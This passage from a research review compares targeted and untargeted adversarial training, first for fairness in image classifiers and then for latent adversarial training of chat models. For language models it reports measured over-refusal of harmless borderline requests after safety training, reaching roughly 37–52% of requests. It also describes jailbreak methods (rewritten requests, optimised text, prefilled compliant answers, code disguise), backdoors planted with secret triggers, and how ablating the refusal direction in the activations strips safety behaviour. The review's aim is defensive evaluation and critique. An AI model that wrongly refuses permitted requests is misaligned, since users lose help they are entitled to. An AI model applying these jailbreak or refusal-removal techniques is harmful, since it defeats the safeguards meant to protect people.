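Because DAFA uses similar loss weights and budgets, a comparison of the two methods' reduced versions shows what the mixture of attacks adds. The figures are worst-class accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10:

| What varies by class | Untargeted attacks for all | Mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither budgets nor loss weights | 26.8% | 28.2% |
| Budgets only | 31.2% | 30.7% |
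| Budgets and loss weights | 36.5% | 38.9% |

Mixing targeted and untargeted attacks changed the result by between −0.5 and +2.4 points. Adjusting the budgets and loss weights added about ten points with either kind of attack. On unaltered images, mixing alone barely changed accuracy on the worst class (66.8% and 66.7%). So most of TRIX's improvement comes from the parts it shares with DAFA, and only small differences support matching the type of attack to the class.

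The paper's mathematical argument doesn't strengthen that case. The paper places one example of each class at even intervals along a line and claims that separating a class from all the others at once takes much larger weights than separating it from just one. But a linear score can't be highest between the ends of the line, so for most classes, no weight achieves this separation. For a class at either end, a weight large enough to separate it from its nearest neighbour also separates it from the rest.

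TRIX revises the earlier claim in practice. FAIR-TAT (2024) presents targeted attacks as a way to make models fairer, but in the 2025 experiments, targeted attacks on every class hurt the weak ones. Medi and colleagues don't discuss this conflict or the reversal of the budgets. It is also unclear why uniform targets helped the worst class by 7.4 points on unaltered images in the FAIR-TAT supplement but hurt cats and dogs in the later test. The first experiment used ordinary adversarial training and the second used TRADES, so the effect may depend on the loss, in which case neither result would support a general rule about targets and fairness.

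### Balance Adversarial Training

FAIR-TAT concentrates its attacks on the classes that the model already tends to predict by mistake. Two years earlier, Sun and colleagues tried to spread the predictions for attacked images evenly over the classes. They distinguish two imbalances: images of some classes take fewer attack steps to misclassify, and attacked images end up in some classes much more often than in others.

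Balance Adversarial Training (BAT) addresses both without choosing any targets. It runs untargeted PGD and stops as soon as the model makes a mistake, which yields two images: the last one that the model still classifies correctly, and the first one that it gets wrong. Hard and easy classes then both supply images close to a boundary, whatever distance the attack had to cover. Training minimises

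$$L(x_{\text{last}}, y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x_{\text{first}})\big) + \alpha\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,p(x_{\text{last}})\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,p(x_{\text{first}})\big)\right],$$

where $U$ gives every class the same probability. The first two terms are TRADES, applied to the boundary images. The last two pull the model's probabilities near a boundary toward an even spread, so that no wrong class stands out as the easiest destination.

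For the last correct image, this penalty amounts to label smoothing. Apart from the overall scale, adding $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)$ to the cross-entropy loss is the same as taking a share $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ of the label from the true class and spreading it evenly over all classes. Smoothed labels helped Wang and Zhang's network look far more robust under PGD than it was, so BAT's robustness also needs testing with stronger attacks.

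Sun and colleagues report these results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, converted here from error rates:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Worst class, clean | 20-step PGD | Worst class, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 86.6% | 68.6% | 47.1% | 18.8% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 84.2% | 63.7% | 52.6% | 26.2% |
| BAT | 87.1% | 74.1% | 55.5% | 29.7% |

BAT came first on every measure. Removing the even-spread penalty lowered worst-class accuracy from 74.1% to 71.2% on unaltered images and from 29.7% to 26.1% under PGD. Applying the penalty only to the last correct image or only to the first wrong one reduced overall accuracy on unaltered images by about two points compared with no penalty, but applying it to both raised that accuracy by two points. Sun and colleagues do not explain why.

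The retests in *TRIX* confirm BAT's gain on unaltered images, with 86.9% overall and 73.4% on the worst class. Under AutoAttack, though, BAT scored 46.0% overall and 18.5% on the worst class, while TRADES scored 49.7% and 23.1%. Gradient masking can't fully explain this gap, because BAT also scored lower than TRADES under PGD in the FAIR-TAT supplement, with 22.1% on the worst class against 25.9%. The original advantage may depend on training details that the retests didn't reproduce.

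In another experiment, Sun and colleagues removed car, frog, ship and truck from the dataset and retrained a network with ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy on its worst class under PGD rose by less than a percentage point, to 19.5%. The network evidently misclassifies images from the weak classes mostly as other weak classes. A rule that spreads targets evenly over all classes therefore directs many attacks at confusions that explain little of the worst class's errors.

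### Recent work by other groups

Other researchers use the confusion matrix to change the training loss but leave the attack untargeted. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) adds a penalty on the spectral norm, or the most a matrix can stretch a vector, of the confusion matrix measured under attack. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) changes the weights of whole classes instead. Its largest gains were on cat and deer, and some stronger classes lost a little robustness.

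Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, keep the information that the false-positive score throws away. They study data in which a few classes have most of the images, and models tend to mistake rare classes for common ones. For each true class $i$ and wrong class $j$, they compute

$$G_{ij} = P_{ij}\,h_j\,A_{ij},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the share of attacked images of class $i$ that the model assigns to $j$, $h_j$ is larger for common classes, and $A_{ij}$ is larger if the two classes have similar internal representations. They keep only the highest values for each true class and penalise the model when the margin of one of those wrong classes gets too close to zero. In the truck example, this method could single out the confusion with birds, whereas FAIR-TAT would mostly aim at cats.

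On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, adding the method to PGD adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 26.3% to 35.3% overall and from 13.2% to 27.9% on the rare classes. That comparison also changed the class weights, the budgets and the correction for class size. RoBal, an earlier method that corrects for class size, had already reached 33.5% overall and 26.7% on the rare classes. The additions to PGD training that Zhao and colleagues tested include CFA and DAFA but not FAIR-TAT, so the main retests of FAIR-TAT are still by its own authors.

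## Language models trained against a specified harmful answer

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a cleverly worded prompt, called a jailbreak, can still get a model to comply. Adversarial training against jailbreaks can be untargeted or targeted, as it can for classifiers. An untargeted attacker makes the refusal less likely, while a targeted attacker makes a specified harmful answer more likely. In two direct comparisons, targeted training protected better against most attacks. Only one of the comparisons tested borderline harmless requests, and both forms of training made the model refuse many more of them.

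### Attacking activations instead of inputs

Unlike pixels, the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) can't change by small amounts, so searching for adversarial prompts takes a lot of computation. Latent adversarial training leaves the prompt alone and alters the model's activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute from the prompt. If $h_\theta$ stands for the layers before the attack and $g_\theta$ for the layers after it, the objectives for one example are:

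| | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attacker | $\max_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$ | $\max_\delta L(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y)$ |
| Targeted attacker | $\min_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, t)$ | $\min_\delta L(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y)$ |
| Model, given the attack | $\min_\theta L(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),\, y)$ | $\min_\theta L(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\, y)$ |

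In the right-hand column, $y$ is the desired reply and $\tilde y$ the harmful one. The attacker uses PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the untargeted form and left the targeted one to future work. They don't expect real attackers to have access to a model's activations, but they hope that attacking the activations can expose failures for which nobody has yet found a prompt. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) then added a target to the attack.

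### Countless wrong answers

The loss on a reply adds up the losses on its tokens:

$$L = -\sum_j \log P(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}).$$

Predicting each token is a classification problem, but the number of possible replies is enormous. With 100 plausible tokens at each of 20 positions, there would be $10^{40}$ replies. Robey and colleagues attack each wrong class in turn, but nobody can do that with every wrong reply, so a single target text has to represent a whole kind of answer.

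A model can also refuse a request in many ways, whereas a picture of a cat has one correct label. An untargeted attacker can therefore raise the loss on the reference refusal by making the model refuse in different words or produce nonsense, and neither output is harmful.

For their jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the attacker two aims. It minimises

$$-\log P(\tilde y) - \log\big(1 - P(y)\big),$$

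so it moves toward the harmful answer and away from the refusal. The model minimises the same expression with $y$ and $\tilde y$ exchanged, plus a loss on ordinary conversations.

Suppose one change to the activations gives the refusal a probability of 0.3 and the harmful answer 0.6, while another produces nonsense and reduces both probabilities to 0.001. An untargeted attacker maximizes the loss on the refusal, which is 1.20 for the first change and 6.91 for the second, so it chooses the nonsense. A targeted attacker minimizes its own loss, which is 0.87 for the first change and 6.91 for the second, so it chooses the harmful answer.

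This is another two-level problem. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a min-max version, in which the attacker maximizes the loss on $y$ minus the loss on $\tilde y$, and the model minimizes that difference.

### Resistance to harmful requests

Sheshadri and colleagues used other language models to write harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They attacked four layers of two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and compared the results with ordinary refusal training, which uses the same kind of data without an attack.

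On Llama 2, attacks in which another model rewrites the request succeeded 12.2% of the time after refusal training and 2.5% after targeted latent training. For attacks that add an optimised string of text, the rates were 21.0% and 0.7%. R2D2, which trains on adversarial text, had attack success rates of 6.5% for rewritten requests and 0.7% for optimised strings, but needed over 700 times as much computation as latent training.

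Training with targeted attacks only on the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the model's input) achieved much of this gain, reaching 3.0% and 1.9% with the same amount of computation. The full method also attacked the inner layers.

They compared the two forms directly using Llama 3. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the other columns give the attacks' success rates.

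| Further training | MMLU | Rewritten request | Answer begun for the model | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Refusal training | 63.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| Untargeted latent attacks | 63.6% | 9.9% | 37.5% | 7.6% |
| Targeted latent attacks | 61.3% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% |

Training with a target helped against all three attacks but lowered MMLU by more than two points. Untargeted training did worse than plain refusal training in the last two columns. The gap was largest when the attacker wrote the beginning of a compliant answer and let the model continue. One likely reason is that the penalty $-\log(1-p)$ lowers a harmful token's score in proportion to its probability $p$, much as cross-entropy does with a wrong class. The targeted attack raises that probability, so training pushes harder against the harmful text. This doesn't explain why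 untargeted training did worse than training with no attack.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) also compared the two forms on Llama 3 8B in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*. HarmBench and AdvBench are collections of harmful requests. The AdvBench column shows the average success rate across five attacks and the plain requests.

| Further training | Rewritten request, HarmBench | Adaptive attack, HarmBench | AdvBench average | Harmless requests refused |
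|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 91.8% | 34.9% | 10.0% |
| Untargeted latent attacks | 39.0% | 85.5% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
| Targeted latent attacks | 11.3% | 12.9% | 16.8% | 44.6% |

The targeted form was again more robust overall, though the margin varied with the requests. The adaptive attack, which searches for an effective prompt template, succeeded against it 12.9% of the time on HarmBench but 67.0% on AdvBench, compared with 77.0% for the untargeted form.

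### Planted behaviours and unwanted knowledge

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour planted in a model during training and set off by a secret trigger. Casper and colleagues planted eight in Llama 2 7B, each linking a keyword to a nonsense string, and then trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples without the triggers. Untargeted latent attacks removed the backdoors better than attacks on the embeddings on one dataset, but worse on another. In some runs, training strengthened the backdoors. This happened even with random changes to the activations, so the attack wasn't the only cause.

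Sheshadri and colleagues trained five models that gave harmful answers when a trigger was present. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one reply over another, and scored the replies with a separate reward model. With the trigger, the average score was −9.3 before training, −6.3 after DPO and 1.9 after DPO with targeted latent attacks. Without the trigger, the two trained versions scored about the same, at 4.0 and 3.9.

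These results look much better than the earlier ones, but the target may not be the reason. The models, backdoors and losses all differed, and the second experiment also trained on harmful text. Its attack also isn't clearly different from an untargeted one. With DPO, the attacker's loss and the model's loss both depend only on how strongly the model favours the harmful reply over the harmless one. The attacker increases this preference and training reduces it, so the targeted attack also maximises the model's own loss, as it would in a classifier with two classes.

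Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model. Here the attacker only raises the probability of the text to be forgotten. Sheshadri and colleagues added such attacks to two existing methods: gradient ascent, which penalises the model for predicting that text, and RMU, which scrambles the activations that text produces. They tested Zephyr 7B on hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%, and then retrained it repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material.

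| Method | MMLU | Hazardous biology | Same, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9% | 62.5% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 48.0% | 37.4% | 63.0% |
| Gradient ascent with latent attacks | 56.6% | 26.9% | 55.4% |
| RMU | 59.2% | 31.9% | 50.3% |
| RMU with latent attacks | 58.0% | 25.0% | 43.0% |

The attacks made both gradient ascent and RMU remove knowledge more thoroughly. They improved general knowledge with gradient ascent but slightly reduced it with RMU. Two examples were still enough to restore much of the lost knowledge, which suggests that training had partly hidden it rather than erased it.

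### Refusing harmless requests

Training a chat model against harmful answers makes it less likely to answer harmful requests, but can make it wrongly refuse more harmless ones. *FAIR-TAT* carries a similar risk for the classes it targets.

Yi and colleagues measured the second mistake, refusing harmless requests, with 130 requests that sound harmful but aren't. Llama 3 8B refused 10.0% of them before latent training, 37.2% after the untargeted form and 44.6% after the targeted form. The increase from 10.0% is far too large to be chance, but the two forms differ by only about ten requests.

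The model's activations suggest a cause. Before adversarial training, its activations for these borderline requests were close to those for plainly harmless ones. After Yi and colleagues adversarially trained the model with their own method, they were between those for harmless and harmful requests.

Sheshadri and colleagues reported much milder side effects. After targeted training, Llama 3 still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. But GPT-4 had written those requests to resemble the harmful ones only in style, and the researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase. Yi and colleagues chose requests that models tend to refuse and also counted indirect refusals.

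Ordinary training data probably helped too. Sheshadri and colleagues limited side effects by also training on conversations from UltraChat, a general chat dataset, without altering the activations. They trained Llama 2 to reproduce the replies. For Llama 3, they penalised the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions, which generally preserved the model's abilities better.

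However, training on general conversations may not stop a model from refusing borderline requests. Yi and colleagues' own method, LATPC, trained on 5,000 harmless requests and 128 borderline ones, but the model still refused 52.3% of borderline test requests. Adding a correction during use, which moves the activations of such requests toward those of harmless ones, lowered the rate to 36.2%, although their main comparison gives 26.2% for what appears to be the same model. If 36.2% is right, LATPC refuses almost as many harmless requests as untargeted latent training. On Mistral 7B, the correction cut refusals from 83.1% to 45.0% but raised the adaptive attack's success rate from 10.7% to 26.4%.

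### Uses and replacements in 2025 and 2026

Latent adversarial training is now a standard baseline and a component of other methods. *MULBERE* (Dunca, Sharma and colleagues) extends the targeted form to several languages and mixes in ordinary chat examples. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses agreement with an undesirable statement about personality as the target. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses latent attacks to prevent leaks of private data, again with harmless prompts and a divergence penalty to keep the model useful.

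Other researchers have looked for attacks that are simpler or need less compute. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) trains small add-ons instead of all the model's weights. Attacks on the embeddings have also become a separate line of work. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which combines embedding attacks with some attacks on the text itself. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) reports that adding a penalty on the embeddings better balances robustness and usefulness. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents latent training as more general than attacking inputs, but warns that adversarial training alone is no "silver bullet".

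One test found a possible weakness in untargeted latent training. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, removed the direction most associated with refusal from the activations of three versions of Llama 2 7B. The version with its original safety training then refused 20.4% of harmful requests, compared with 16.9% for the one given untargeted latent training and 38.1% for the one trained with attacks on its embeddings. The first two figures are too close to show a reliable difference. Latent training had also concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in fewer directions, which may make it easier for someone with access to the model's internals to remove refusals.

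Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) challenge targeted adversarial training most directly. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, they argue that a fixed harmful answer prepares a model for only one kind of failure, whereas real jailbreaks may use role-play, computer code or another language. Their attacker has no target text. It learns many directions in which to shift an early layer so as to cause large and varied shifts in a later one.

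To measure this, they put each direction's average effect on the later layer into a column of a matrix and maximise the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Two columns of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles, so the attacker does better by finding directions with different effects.

The table averages their harmfulness scores over seven attacks. Lower scores are safer.

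| Model | Before | Targeted latent training | Target-free training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 |

On Llama 3, about two-thirds of the advantage over targeted training comes from one attack, which disguises requests as code. Without that attack, the averages are 4.5 and 3.5.

Chen and colleagues also report that target-free training causes fewer refusals of harmless requests than targeted training, but their figures need checking. For targeted training, the refusal rate is almost exactly 3.86 times the original model's rate on all three models. The multiples for the other three baselines are also constant across the models, at about 3.00, 3.24 and 2.75. Separate measurements would hardly ever agree so closely.

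The Qwen2.5 experiment compared training against one targeted direction with training against 64 varied target-free directions and against all 512. Both target-free versions were about equally robust, and more robust than the targeted one. This doesn't show that the target was the problem, because the targeted version also used fewer directions. Training against 64 different harmful answers to each request, or against a single target-free direction, would separate the effect of the target from that of the number of directions.
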